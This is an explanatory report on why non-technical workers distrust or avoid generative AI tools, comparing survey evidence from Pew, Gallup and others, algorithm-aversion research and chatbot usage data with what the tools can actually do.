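# Why non-technical workers distrust AI tools: perceived and actual capabilities of generative AI

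## What distrust and the capability gap mean, and how they are measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content in response to instructions. Most people encounter it as a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Many workers never use one and doubt that it would help them. Two explanations are common, especially for non-technical workers, meaning those of any education or rank whose jobs lie outside software, data and engineering. One is that these workers think of AI mainly as a copywriting tool and see no use for it in their own jobs. The other is that they distrust it because they are unfamiliar with it.

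A payroll administrator might have read about ChatGPT and have a nephew who uses it for homework, yet never have opened it herself. A pollster would count her as a non-user, someone who reports never using generative AI. She still has a mental model of the tool, an idea of what it is, what it is for and how it fails, formed from headlines and other people's remarks.

If she opened a chatbot in December 2026, it could read a contract, a spreadsheet or a photographed receipt and answer questions about it. Office versions work inside ordinary programs. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) describes a 2025 pilot in which staff of the North Carolina Department of Transportation learned to use Microsoft 365 Copilot to draft documents, summarise email threads, take meeting notes and build presentations.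 An AI agent, a generative AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, can open files, run programs and search the web. She could ask one to compare last month's timesheets with the payroll and list the mismatches. Agents still make mistakes, and they do better on some kinds of professional work than on others. Results also depend on the version she tries, since the free tier, the unpaid version of a product, often runs a weaker model or sets tight limits.

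The capability gap is the difference between what a person believes AI can do and what it does when someone tests it. People can overestimate or underestimate what AI can do.

### Four reasons to leave a chatbot alone

Suppose an employer asks a payroll clerk whether she trusts AI, and she says no. She may think a chatbot cannot do payroll work at all, or that it can but will get one payslip in twenty wrong. She may object on principle, because developers trained the software on other people's writing or because she expects colleagues to lose their jobs to it. Or she may have no interest in AI, because her payroll package works and she has never wondered whether something else would work better.

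These answers call for different evidence. A demonstration might persuade someone who thinks the task is impossible, and a low error rate might reassure someone who worries about reliability. Neither should persuade someone who objects to how companies built the tool. The trust that matters at work is willingness to rely on a tool's output when an error would have consequences. Someone who objects on principle may still trust the tool a great deal in this sense.

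Doubt about reliability also extends well beyond non-users. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people, representative of the US population, in which 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. That belief is correct, and a person can hold it and still use a chatbot every day.

Attitude questionnaires can hide why people distrust AI. Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, built a four-item scale for attitudes to AI as a co-worker and tested it on 296 Polish students. They define a positive attitude as believing that working with AI improves performance and accepting it on moral grounds. This definition is more careful than the older scales they review, several of which leave out moral concerns. But if a researcher adds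 the items into one score, a student who thinks AI is useless and a student who thinks it is morally wrong can get the same result.

Some workers don't use AI tools even though they have no doubts about them. Adoption friction is anything that stops a worker from using a tool they believe would help, such as an employer's ban. Researchers cannot distinguish this friction from distrust using a survey that only measures use.

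### From belief to use, and from use to belief

Most workplace studies of these questions use the technology acceptance model. *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) proposed the model for 1980s office software. Perceived usefulness is how much a person thinks a tool would improve their work. Perceived ease of use is how little effort they think it would take to use. The two beliefs shape the intention to use a tool, and the intention leads to use. Ease matters partly because people who expect a tool to be easy also tend to expect it to be useful. Davis found that perceived ease correlated with current use at 0.45 in one study and with future use at 0.59 in another, and that usefulness had the stronger correlation in both.

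Researchers usually measure these beliefs by asking people to rate a few statements from 1 to 5. *Technology Acceptance Model* (Marikyan and Papagiannidis, 2023) reports that the model explains about 40% of the variance in acceptance on average. An extended version adds reasons why people find a tool useful, including job relevance (whether it applies to the worker's job), output quality and the opinions of people who matter to the worker. The payroll administrator's worry about wrong payslips fits under output quality, and her lack of interest is close to low job relevance. The model has no obvious place for moral objections or for whether the beliefs are true, so a worker who wrongly thinks a chatbot is useless fits it as well as one who is right.

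The expectation-confirmation model describes what happens after someone has tried a tool. Bhattacherjee (2001), in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance*, adapted it from research on consumer satisfaction and tested it on users of online banking. In the model, users compare their experience of a system with what they expected. If the system meets or exceeds their expectations, they are satisfied and think it more useful, and both make them more likely to keep using it. If it falls short, satisfaction and perceived usefulness drop. The same output can therefore please one user and disappoint another with higher expectations. According to the review *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, satisfaction affects continued use more than perceived usefulness does, and bad experiences weigh more than good ones.

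The review also lists the theory's weak points. The theory treats expectations as fixed, although people revise them as they learn. Employees may report the expectations they think their managers or peers want to hear. And people who expect nothing in particular can be content with poor performance, as many early users of Windows were. A more basic limit is that the theory applies to the payroll administrator only if she tries a chatbot, because until then she has no experience to judge. It would apply very well to a colleague who tried one in 2023, got a silly answer and never went back.

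### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists studied distrust of algorithms years before ChatGPT appeared. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a human forecaster and a statistical model. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well MBA students had done. Some saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants alongside the true results, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

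The model predicted the students' results much better than the humans did, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.16. Yet people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing a human make errors did not consistently lower confidence in the human, although those errors were larger than the model's.

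In the experiments on "algorithm aversion", people who had seen no forecasts had more confidence in the model than in the human, so the results do not show the general dislike of machines that the name suggests. In a study where the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers, these people expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right. People who had seen the model perform expected about 15, which was closer but still too high. Their mistake was in how they compared the model with the human, whom they often bet on instead and who got about 2 right.

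*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported what looked like the opposite result. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, all received advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Half read that the advice came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the first guess and the advice. Someone who went from 143 to 152 pounds would score 0.45. The average score was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when it was labelled as other people's. The pattern also held for predictions about pop songs and romantic attraction. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the attraction result, they expected, on average, that people would prefer human advice.

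The two papers are compatible, as Logg and colleagues point out. Their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and participants in the earlier paper had not avoided the algorithm before seeing its mistakes either. The alternative also matters, since 88% of participants preferred an algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. If the results carry over to chatbots, unfamiliarity alone should not produce distrust, but a bad first experience might. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier experiments with AI agents, in which people tended to overestimate the agents' abilities unless their first experiences exposed a weakness.

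These findings may not apply to chatbots. The algorithms were a forecasting formula and an average of other people's guesses, and participants could compare the numbers they produced with a right answer, which a letter or a summary doesn't have. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), proposes that people's preference for or against AI depends on the task. According to MIT Sloan, it covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants. People preferred AI where they considered it more capable than a human and the task did not call for a personal touch. Control may also matter. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, and a worker can edit anything a chatbot writes.

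### Four ways to measure the gap

The most direct method is to ask people what AI can do and then test it. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with 24 short tasks and 1,237 Americans. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI, and another group did them. The predictions for unaided work were accurate on average, but people using AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. Because different people made the predictions and did the tasks, the result describes groups and cannot show that a given person was wrong. Tests like this also go out of date quickly. This one used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced with much stronger models by the time the paper appeared. Some of its tasks were also very small, such as naming an Olympic medallist.

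Where nobody has run a test, researchers can compare workers' beliefs with expert ratings of what AI can do. Ratings can cover whole occupations cheaply, but they are still opinions, they become outdated as the tools change, and few people know both the job and the tool well. Expertise in the job can even mislead people. Logg and colleagues gave 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public the same advice on forecasts, some of them geopolitical. The professionals gave the advice little weight, and those told it came from an algorithm forecast less accurately than the public did.

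A third method compares the same people's beliefs before and after use. In the North Carolina pilot, Shoghli and colleagues surveyed employees before they had Copilot and again in the eighth week, and matched the answers of 124 people. Perceived usefulness fell, but the cause is hard to identify because employees also received training throughout the pilot, and because the first questionnaire asked about expectations while the second asked about experience. In repeated surveys, people who give extreme answers the first time also tend to give milder ones the second time, even if their opinion has not changed. Some sceptics will therefore seem more positive and some enthusiasts less so, whatever the tool does.

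Opinions formed after using a tool may also be a poor measure of its capability. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six language models, the systems behind chatbots, with a description that was accurate, too flattering or too modest. After three tasks, the ratings had moved towards the model's real ability, but the gap between models described too favourably and those described too modestly had not fully closed. Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their opinion changed, but how well they did on the tasks did not. The description did not affect the quality of the finished work, so a before-and-after survey can record a change of opinion that is unrelated to capability.

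Finally, pollsters can compare the opinions of non-users and users. Large surveys make this easy, but it is the weakest of the four methods for judging whose view of AI is accurate. People who expect a tool to help are more likely to use it, so the difference in opinion may have come before the difference in use. The groups may also differ in occupation, in what their employers allow, and in AI literacy (knowledge of how AI systems work), which researchers measure with a test or by self-report. Users are not a reliable standard either. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, how often people used AI did not predict how badly they misjudged the time it would save.

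The line between the groups is uncertain because people describe their own AI use poorly. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody predicted they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% of those given the task did. People may be better at reporting what they have already done.

### When the doubter is right

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a simple model of a worker to show both directions of the gap. The AI succeeds with probability 0.65. A worker who believes the figure is 0.7 delegates too much and risks relying on bad output. One who believes it is 0.6 does more by hand, which avoids some harmful delegation but forgoes some of the AI's benefit. Workers do best with calibrated trust, which is high where the tool is reliable and low where it is not.

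So a sceptic can judge AI more accurately than an enthusiast. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes on a logic problem. But those who used it took nearly two minutes longer than those who worked alone, partly because they had to read long, confusing answers.

A worker can also have an accurate belief about the tool and still be right to refuse it. Suppose a chatbot saves the payroll administrator ten minutes per query but gets 10% of queries wrong, and she misses these errors, which take three hours each to repair. Repairs then average eighteen minutes per query, more than the chatbot saves. If it got only 5% wrong, repairs would average nine minutes, and she would save one minute per query. A colleague who uses the same chatbot for first drafts, where a mistake takes a minute to fix, saves time at either error rate. Asked in a survey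 whether they trust AI, the administrator could say no and the colleague yes, even if they agree on how often it is wrong.

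## Writing copy as the common picture of generative AI

Copywriting, strictly speaking, means writing text that sells something, such as advertisements and product descriptions. The claim that non-users see AI as a copywriting tool can have this strict meaning, or it can mean more loosely that they see AI as software for writing emails, essays and articles. Either view would give the payroll administrator a reason to ignore chatbots, because she writes no advertisements and spends most of her working day on timesheets, tax codes and deductions.

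### What Americans think of first

The simplest test of the claim would be to ask non-users what they think generative AI is for. In a related survey in February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults, both users and non-users, to name in a few words the first type of AI that comes to mind. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, 7% images and videos, and 3% search engines.

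In the full results from Pew Research Center (2026), 1% of adults gave an answer in the category for writing and editing, and fewer than 0.5% named AI agents. Pew gives no separate figures for non-users, but 51% of adults in the same survey said they do not use chatbots. If everyone who mentioned writing came from this group, they would make up at most about 3% of it, even allowing for rounding.

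Writing is not the first thing non-users associate with AI, but they might still think of a chatbot as a writing tool. Asking for a "type" of AI invites people to name a product or technology, and someone who answers "ChatGPT" might see it as an essay writer, a search engine or someone to talk to. The 29% who named chatbots could include many people who think of them mainly as writing tools, or very few. Pew also asked non-users why they do not use chatbots, but it published no question about what they thought the tools could do.

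### How a writing picture could have spread

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI opened to developers in 2020, produced only text. Two of the best-known start-ups to build on it, Copy.ai and Jasper, sold tools for writing marketing copy. A customer chose a template, such as an advertisement or a product description, typed in a few details and picked from several drafts. Marketing was a sensible place to begin because a slogan has no single right answer and someone usually reads it before it is published. These companies sold mainly to marketers and small businesses. A payroll administrator would probably never have come across them, so they are unlikely to have had much direct influence on non-users.

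ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, reached far more people. Its main feature was an empty text box, which didn't list what the tool could do the way a spreadsheet program's menus do. Newcomers had to guess, and a tool that takes in words and gives back words looks like a tool for writing. OpenAI later added web search, image generation and many other features, but *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) still described exchanging text messages as the most typical way of using it.

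Much of the early news coverage was about writing too. In September 2020 the *Guardian* ran an opinion article generated by GPT-3. After ChatGPT's release, news stories covered student essays and copywriters who had lost clients. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months, partly for limits on AI. People who had never used a chatbot could have followed these stories. People who write for a living also took up the tools early, and marketers and journalists were among the Danish workers most likely to use ChatGPT.

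Non-users also come across AI text without looking for it. In Pew's 2026 survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while only 49% used chatbots. So at least 11% of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot. That is about a fifth of chatbot non-users, and the true share is probably higher. But these summaries answer questions, so they probably suggest a reference tool more than a copywriter. Pew did not measure which kind of AI output non-users see most often. It may be text, but when asked what came to mind, more people named images and videos than writing.

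The products, the text box and the search summaries exist, but their effect on how people picture generative AI is an inference, because Pew did not ask people where their associations came from.

### What people ask chatbots to do at work

The common picture of generative AI as a writing tool is a fairly accurate description of how people use chatbots at work. Chatterji and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted the messages into 24 categories without any person reading them, and the researchers grouped the categories into seven topics. In June 2025, about 27% of messages were for work, and 40% of those were about writing. Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, came second at 24% of work messages, and technical help made up about 10%.

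In about two-thirds of all writing messages, whether for work or not, users asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or summarise text they had supplied, so "copywriting" is a poor name for most of this use. They asked for new text in only the remaining third.

Marketing text seems to be a small part of what people use generative AI for at work. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analysed more than 800,000 work messages from US ChatGPT users in eight occupational groups, including finance, legal, sales and human resources. Marketing tasks of all kinds accounted for 8.9% of messages on average among people who did not work in marketing.

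The 40% figure also depends on how researchers sort the messages. "Writing" describes the form of what a user wants, so requests to shorten a sales report or translate a safety notice both count. Chatterji and colleagues also sorted the work messages by purpose, using the US Department of Labor's list of work activities. About 81% fell under two broad headings, one for finding, recording and interpreting information and the other for making decisions, solving problems, giving advice and thinking creatively, so much of the writing is evidently a step in some other task.

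Newer data from OpenAI show a similar pattern. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing made up 39.6% of work messages in OpenAI Signals, the company's current data series for these figures. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), creating written and visual materials was still the leading work use in the first quarter of the year, but its share had fallen as more specialised tasks became popular. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026 with messages up to September, still lists writing among the topics that come up more often at work than elsewhere. All of these figures exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other long tasks, so they probably understate technical and specialised work.

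Other collections of conversations give similar results. Ma and colleagues examined 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of chats from people who got free chatbot access in return for sharing their transcripts. Writing made up 38.3% of the work conversations, though these included academic work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that writing was the largest work topic in every country, at 28% to 42%.

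The Australian data also suggest that the picture of generative AI as a writing tool would have been most accurate in the early years. Writing made up 53.7% of all conversations in November 2023 and again exceeded half in February and March 2024, but it became less dominant from late 2024. This is weak evidence about how use developed in general, because WildChat's users are not typical of Australians and the mix of users may have changed over time.

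Microsoft's records come closer to ordinary office work. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 175,274 prompts sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot's chat during one week in February 2026. Almost a quarter were requests to edit text, and about 10% were general questions. Among staff in human resources and administration, the group closest to the payroll administrator, 31% of prompts were requests to change existing content, 12% were for new content and 28% were for information. Over the summer of 2025, the share of prompts about improving content had risen from under 22% to 28.5%, while the share seeking information fell. This shift towards writing among office workers came as writing was making up a smaller share of consumers' ChatGPT messages.

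In two surveys of US adults, more people had used a chatbot for research than for writing. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 employed adults in October 2024, including 1,877 who had ever used a chatbot for work. *Close encounters of the AI kind*, from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future research centre, reports a January 2025 survey of 500 adults who used chatbots for any purpose, only half of whom were asked some of the questions.

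| Use | Workers who had used a chatbot for work (Pew Research Center, October 2024) | Chatbot users, for any purpose (Imagining the Digital Future, January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 57% | 64% |
| Editing text | 52% | – |
| Drafting text | 47% | 38% (including presentations) |
| Emails | – | 42% |
| Summarising | 40% | 47% |
| Finding ideas | 35% | 55% |
| Data analysis or code | 27% | 23% (code only) |
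| Images or videos | 21% | – |

Verasight's *Generating ideas is what people use AI for most* had a similar result in January 2025, when 36% of 1,000 US adults said they regularly used AI for ideas and 26% for emails.

The surveys and the message records differ partly because the surveys count people who use a chatbot for each task, while the records count messages. A worker who has a chatbot polish ten emails a day and look into one question a week counts once under editing and once under research in a survey. In a message record, her working week appears as fifty editing requests and one research request. Pew's survey also lists drafting, editing and summarising separately, while Chatterji and colleagues count all three as writing. Writing is therefore the most frequent use at work, but many people who use chatbots for writing also use them for something else.

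### Uses that have little to do with writing

Picturing generative AI as a writing tool would mislead the payroll administrator most about spreadsheet work. Few recorded messages involve such work. Data analysis made up 0.4% of all ChatGPT messages in the study by Chatterji and colleagues and, including work on Excel files, 1.5% of Copilot prompts in the study by Counts and colleagues. But these figures measure how often people ask for this work and are weak evidence of what the tools can do. They also leave some of it out, because Counts and colleagues studied only Copilot's chat and did not count people who used AI features directly on a document or spreadsheet. Counting messages also gives a request to fix one comma the same weight as a request to check a year of invoices.

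More people have tried such features than the message counts suggest. In the Elon University survey, 34% of the 261 chatbot users asked said they had used AI inside a spreadsheet program. The margin of error is 7 points, but even the low end is 27%. The figure would also include people who had tried the feature only once, not just regular users.

Chin and Richmond classed 61.5% of work messages as generic, meaning that they concerned tasks almost every office job includes, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings. The other 38.5% concerned tasks that belong to particular occupations, and more than two-fifths of these belonged to an occupation other than the user's own. Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks in each of the seven groups outside finance. Fixing computer problems was equally common among the engineering tasks that non-engineers brought to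 ChatGPT. In the report's example, a salesperson who once passed a customer dataset to an analyst can now explore it without help. Chin and Richmond recorded what people asked for but did not check whether the answers were right.

Multi-step tasks are even further from the common picture of AI as a writing tool. OpenAI reports that all its departments, including legal and recruiting, now use Codex as their main AI tool. Until August 2025, Codex accounted for less than 10% of the average employee's AI use. By May 2026, 80.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had given it at least one task that OpenAI estimated would take a person more than half an hour. Neither group resembles the general workforce, since OpenAI's lawyers work alongside the people who build Codex, and individual Codex users have already chosen to try an agent.

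Most workers have less chance to see this kind of use. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that firms in the top 10% for AI use generate 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as typical firms and make more use of features that connect agents to company information and tools. In a typical firm, the AI use that a payroll administrator notices is probably a colleague's tidier email. This is a guess, because OpenAI measured output and did not ask what anyone had seen colleagues do.

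People also seem to learn what a chatbot can do through trial and error, which non-users don't go through. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people who had opened accounts since October 2025 had tried twice as many kinds of task after six months as in their first 28 days. The count is cumulative, so it cannot fall, and a task tried once counts as much as a habitual one. Still, it suggests that even people who chose to sign up began with a narrow set of uses.

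The common picture of generative AI may already be shifting from copy towards images. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia, which includes making and analysing pictures, was the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT, at 7.8% of messages in the second quarter of 2026. Hearing mainly about AI images gives an accountant no more reason to try a chatbot than hearing mainly about AI copy.

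### When workers see no use for a chatbot in their job

A worker who thinks a chatbot only produces text, and whose job involves little text, has no reason to use one, even if she thinks it writes well. This reflects low job relevance rather than distrust.

In an October 2024 survey, Pew asked 2,106 workers who had heard about chatbots in the workplace, but had never used one for their own work, why they had not. For 62%, a major reason was that their job had no use for chatbots. Lack of interest was a major reason for 38%, and not knowing how to use chatbots was one for 17%. Among those who were not self-employed, 16% said a major reason was that their employer banned them.

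These answers fit the idea that a narrow picture of AI keeps people away, but they fit other explanations equally well. Pew did not ask the workers what they thought a chatbot does. A nurse might know that chatbots can analyse data and still see no use for one on a ward. Of all the workers in the survey, 48% said their job involved manual or physical labour, and many of them may be right to see no use for a chatbot in their work. Counts and colleagues estimate that moving objects and other physical activities account for 23% of all work in the US labour market, and they found practically no use of Copilot for these activities.

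Another question in the same Pew survey, about how much of their job could be done with AI, suggests that some workers see more use for AI in general than for chatbots. Among workers who had heard about AI in the workplace but did little or none of their own job with it, about four in ten thought AI could do at least some of their job, and fewer than a quarter thought it could do none. Some of them may think that AI such as robots or scheduling software could help them but that a chatbot could not, though Pew did not publish how the same workers answered both questions.

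Workers may also underestimate how much they write. Counts and colleagues compared Copilot use in banking, consulting and manufacturing with official descriptions of the work in those industries. Editing documents made up a far larger share of Copilot use than of the work in those descriptions. They suggest that people in many jobs write and edit, although few job descriptions mention it. The payroll administrator might say that she hardly writes anything, then spend half an hour writing to an employee to explain why his overtime will appear on next month's payslip.

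## What non-users say in the Gallup and Pew surveys of February 2026

In large US surveys in February 2026, Gallup and Pew Research Center asked people who do not use AI why they don't. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees about AI at work, while Pew surveyed adults, employed or not, about using chatbots for any purpose. A payroll administrator who asks ChatGPT for recipes but never uses AI at work would count as a non-user in Gallup's survey and a user in Pew's.

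### Reasons in workplaces that offer AI

Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports the reasons given by employees whose organisations make AI tools available, so lack of access cannot explain their answers. Infrequent users use AI at work a few times a month or a few times a year.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% | 10 points |
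| Concerned about data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% | 5 points |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% | 18 points |
| Do not believe AI can assist with their work | 39% | 22% | 17 points |

Non-users most often say they prefer their current way of working, but more than a third of infrequent users also give this reason. Concern about privacy and security is almost equally common in both groups. Someone can worry about where the data goes and still ask a chatbot to shorten a harmless email. The two groups differ most on ethics and usefulness, and Kemp concludes that these are the main barriers to starting.

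That conclusion assumes that the beliefs came before the decision not to use AI. Using AI may have caused some of the difference, because people who have used it a few times have had a chance to see it help. The question about usefulness is also ambiguous. More than a fifth of infrequent users said they did not believe AI could assist with their work, although they use it at work. They may have meant most of their work, or the parts that matter, and many non-users may have meant the same.

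The four percentages for non-users add up to 171%, so many people gave more than one reason, but the totals do not show how the answers overlap. Anywhere from none to all of the 39% who doubt that AI can help might also object to it on ethical grounds. Someone convinced by a demonstration that AI can help might still have other reasons not to use it.

Two further reasons were less common. O'Brien and Sanders (2026) report in *‘I don’t need help’* that about a quarter of non-users with access had used AI at work and did not find it helpful, and about two in ten did not feel prepared to use it effectively. Gallup counts as users only those who use AI at work at least a few times a year, so its non-users include people who tried it and stopped. Jones (2026) reports in *Why your employees aren’t using AI* that some non-users also feared being replaced.

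### Pew's non-users

*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports how the 2,502 people who never use a chatbot, about half of Pew's sample, rated five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about personal information for 54%, distrust of the accuracy of the answers for 45%, not knowing how to use chatbots for 29% and expecting others to judge them for 3%. Of these non-users, 67% thought they were unlikely to start using a chatbot in the next 12 months and 5% thought it very or extremely likely.

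Many of these non-users are not workers. Among adults aged 65 and over, 77% never use a chatbot, compared with 34% of those under 30. Pew Research Center found that 59% of adults worked for pay and that 40% of those workers did not use chatbots, so workers made up only about 46% of non-users. The percentages for each reason combine workers' answers with those of retired people and others without a job.

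Pew's figures for workers also count against the idea that people avoid AI at work because it is unfamiliar. 40% of workers did not use chatbots at all, and another 22% used them but not for their job. So more than a third of the workers who didn't use chatbots for their job were already using them for something else. Most of the remaining non-users had probably at least heard of chatbots. Only 13% of adults had heard nothing about them, down from 28% in August 2024, and these adults would make up at most about a quarter of non-users.

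Pew did not offer "a chatbot could not help me" as a reason. People who thought so may have chosen lack of interest instead, which makes the 60% hard to interpret. A retired electrician with nothing to ask a chatbot and an accountant who thinks it can only write poems could have given the same answer.

### Which reasons better information could change

Of the reasons non-users gave Gallup, the belief that AI cannot assist with their job is the most directly about capability, so a demonstration could change a worker's mind if the belief is wrong. Distrust of accuracy, one of the reasons on Pew's list, is also about capability, but information could either increase or reduce it. For example, a payroll administrator who assumed that chatbots rarely make mistakes with tax codes would trust them less after seeing a test in which they often did.

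Lack of interest and a preference for the current way of working are harder to classify. Some people are uninterested because they think AI has nothing to offer them, and they might reconsider if they knew more. Others know what it offers and don't want it. O'Brien and Sanders interviewed Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland who uses AI every week for mundane tasks. Colleagues have told her it could make her slides, but she prefers to make them herself because she spent time learning how. She may not be unusual. In King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), 41% of the 1,215 UK workers surveyed said they had deliberately done a task without AI to maintain a skill.

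People who do not know how to use a chatbot, or who feel unprepared, need practice more than a list of what it can do. The payroll administrator could learn from a news story that chatbots can compare two spreadsheets and still not know what to type or how to check the result.

Privacy concerns depend on where the data goes and who can see it. An employer could answer some of them with a clear rule about which files staff may upload, or with a contract that stops the supplier from training on company data. Learning that AI can do more might even increase the concern, since an agent that compares timesheets with the payroll has to open files containing everyone's pay. But privacy concerns don't always prevent use. In Pew's survey, 71% of all adults expected increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure. Even if that 71% included every non-user, it must also have included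 about two-fifths of chatbot users.

Learning more about AI's capabilities is least likely to change an ethical objection, and could strengthen one that is based on fear for colleagues' jobs. Facts about the employer's plans can still matter, for example if a worker overestimates how many jobs her employer intends to cut.

These surveys can also miss a lack of knowledge, because people can only report reasons they are aware of. A worker who has never heard that a chatbot can read a photographed receipt will not give that lack of knowledge as her reason for not using one. She is more likely to say that she has no interest or prefers her current method. The shares who say they don't know how to use AI, 29% in Pew's survey and about two in ten in Gallup's, may therefore leave out many people who would think differently if they knew more.

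### How many of the 39% are right

Nobody tested AI on the jobs of the 39% who do not believe it can assist with their work, so it is not known how many of them are right. Kemp accepts that current generative AI can do less in some occupations than in others. Differences in use between industries fit this. In August 2025, Gallup found that 76% of employees in technology used AI in their job at least a few times a year, compared with 38% in manufacturing, 37% in healthcare and 33% in retail.

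But these figures measure use, and workers might not use a tool because it cannot help them or because they have never noticed that it could. A third of retail employees had found some use for AI. A shop assistant who restocks shelves has little to gain from a chatbot, but the shop's supervisor, who writes the rota and answers suppliers' emails, has more.

The International Monetary Fund, cited by King's College London, estimates that AI could potentially perform or enhance the jobs of about 70% of workers in the UK and about 60% in other advanced economies. If the second figure holds for the United States, about 40% of workers there have jobs in which AI is of little use, and they are probably more likely than others to be non-users. Most of the 39% could then be right. But the 39% all work for organisations that offer AI, which probably employ more office staff than average, and that makes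 it more likely that some of them are wrong. The estimate also describes occupations, so it cannot show whether any one worker is right.

People seem to underestimate how many jobs AI could affect. King's College London asked members of the UK public to guess the International Monetary Fund's estimate, and the median answer was 35%, half the actual figure. Workers guessed 40%. In the same survey, 48% of workers said AI could do very little or none of their daily work to at least their own standard, including 55% of those without higher education and 43% of graduates. That question sets a higher bar than Gallup's, because a chatbot that writes a worse letter than an experienced clerk may still save her time on the first draft.

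AI users' experience gives the doubters some support, at least in service jobs. O'Brien and Sanders report that 45% of AI users in service jobs said it had improved their productivity, compared with about six in ten users in managerial, healthcare and technology roles. Relatively few people in healthcare use AI, but most of those who do report a benefit, so some non-users there may be underestimating it. These figures probably overstate AI's benefits, however, because people who found it useful are more likely to have kept using it.

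Some people whose work consists largely of reading and writing still choose not to use generative AI. *Opting Out of AI* (2025) surveyed 294 full-time university faculty members in the United States, more than a third of whom had made that choice. A chatbot can help lecturers prepare handouts, summarise research and answer emails, which suggests that a lack of relevant tasks is not the only reason people avoid AI.

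Many of the 39% are probably right about the main part of their job, but fewer are likely to be right about all of it. A chatbot cannot wash and dress a patient for a care worker. But she may also have to write a handover note at the end of every shift, and a chatbot could help her with that if her employer allowed it.

### People who have tried AI and still avoid it

Roughly one in four non-users had previously used AI at work and found it unhelpful, so their doubts rest on some experience. The figure does not show which tool they used, when they tried it or what they asked it to do.

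One bad trial of AI is weak evidence about tasks a worker has not tried it on, because disappointing starts are common. In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, Kemp reports a later Gallup survey in which only 45% of employees who used AI for one or two purposes said it had improved their productivity, compared with 90% of those who used it for seven or more. Kemp points out that this does not prove that adding uses makes people more productive, since employees who see more value in AI may look for more ways to use it.

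People can also separate tasks that suit AI from tasks that don't. Elizabeth Bloch, an employment lawyer in Louisiana whom O'Brien and Sanders interviewed, uses ChatGPT to make her letters and emails more diplomatic. But she distrusts AI with case law because she has tried it for legal research and found that it invents information, even in products built for lawyers.

*Resistance to Generative AI* (2025), a Brigham Young University study by Jacob Steffen, Taylor Wells and colleagues, examined this kind of selective avoidance. The researchers first asked experienced users to describe situations in which they had chosen not to use generative AI and to explain why. In a second survey based on those answers, participants rated how likely they were to use or avoid AI in each situation and how much various concerns mattered to them. Concerns about output quality, ethics and the loss of human connection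 all predicted avoidance, as did some personal characteristics, such as a strong need for social connection.

BYU's news report on the study calls these people "non-users", which could mislead readers. They already used generative AI but left it out of particular tasks, so the study is not evidence of why other people never start using it. Many of the situations were also far from ordinary office work, including writing a eulogy, creating art and making a major life decision.

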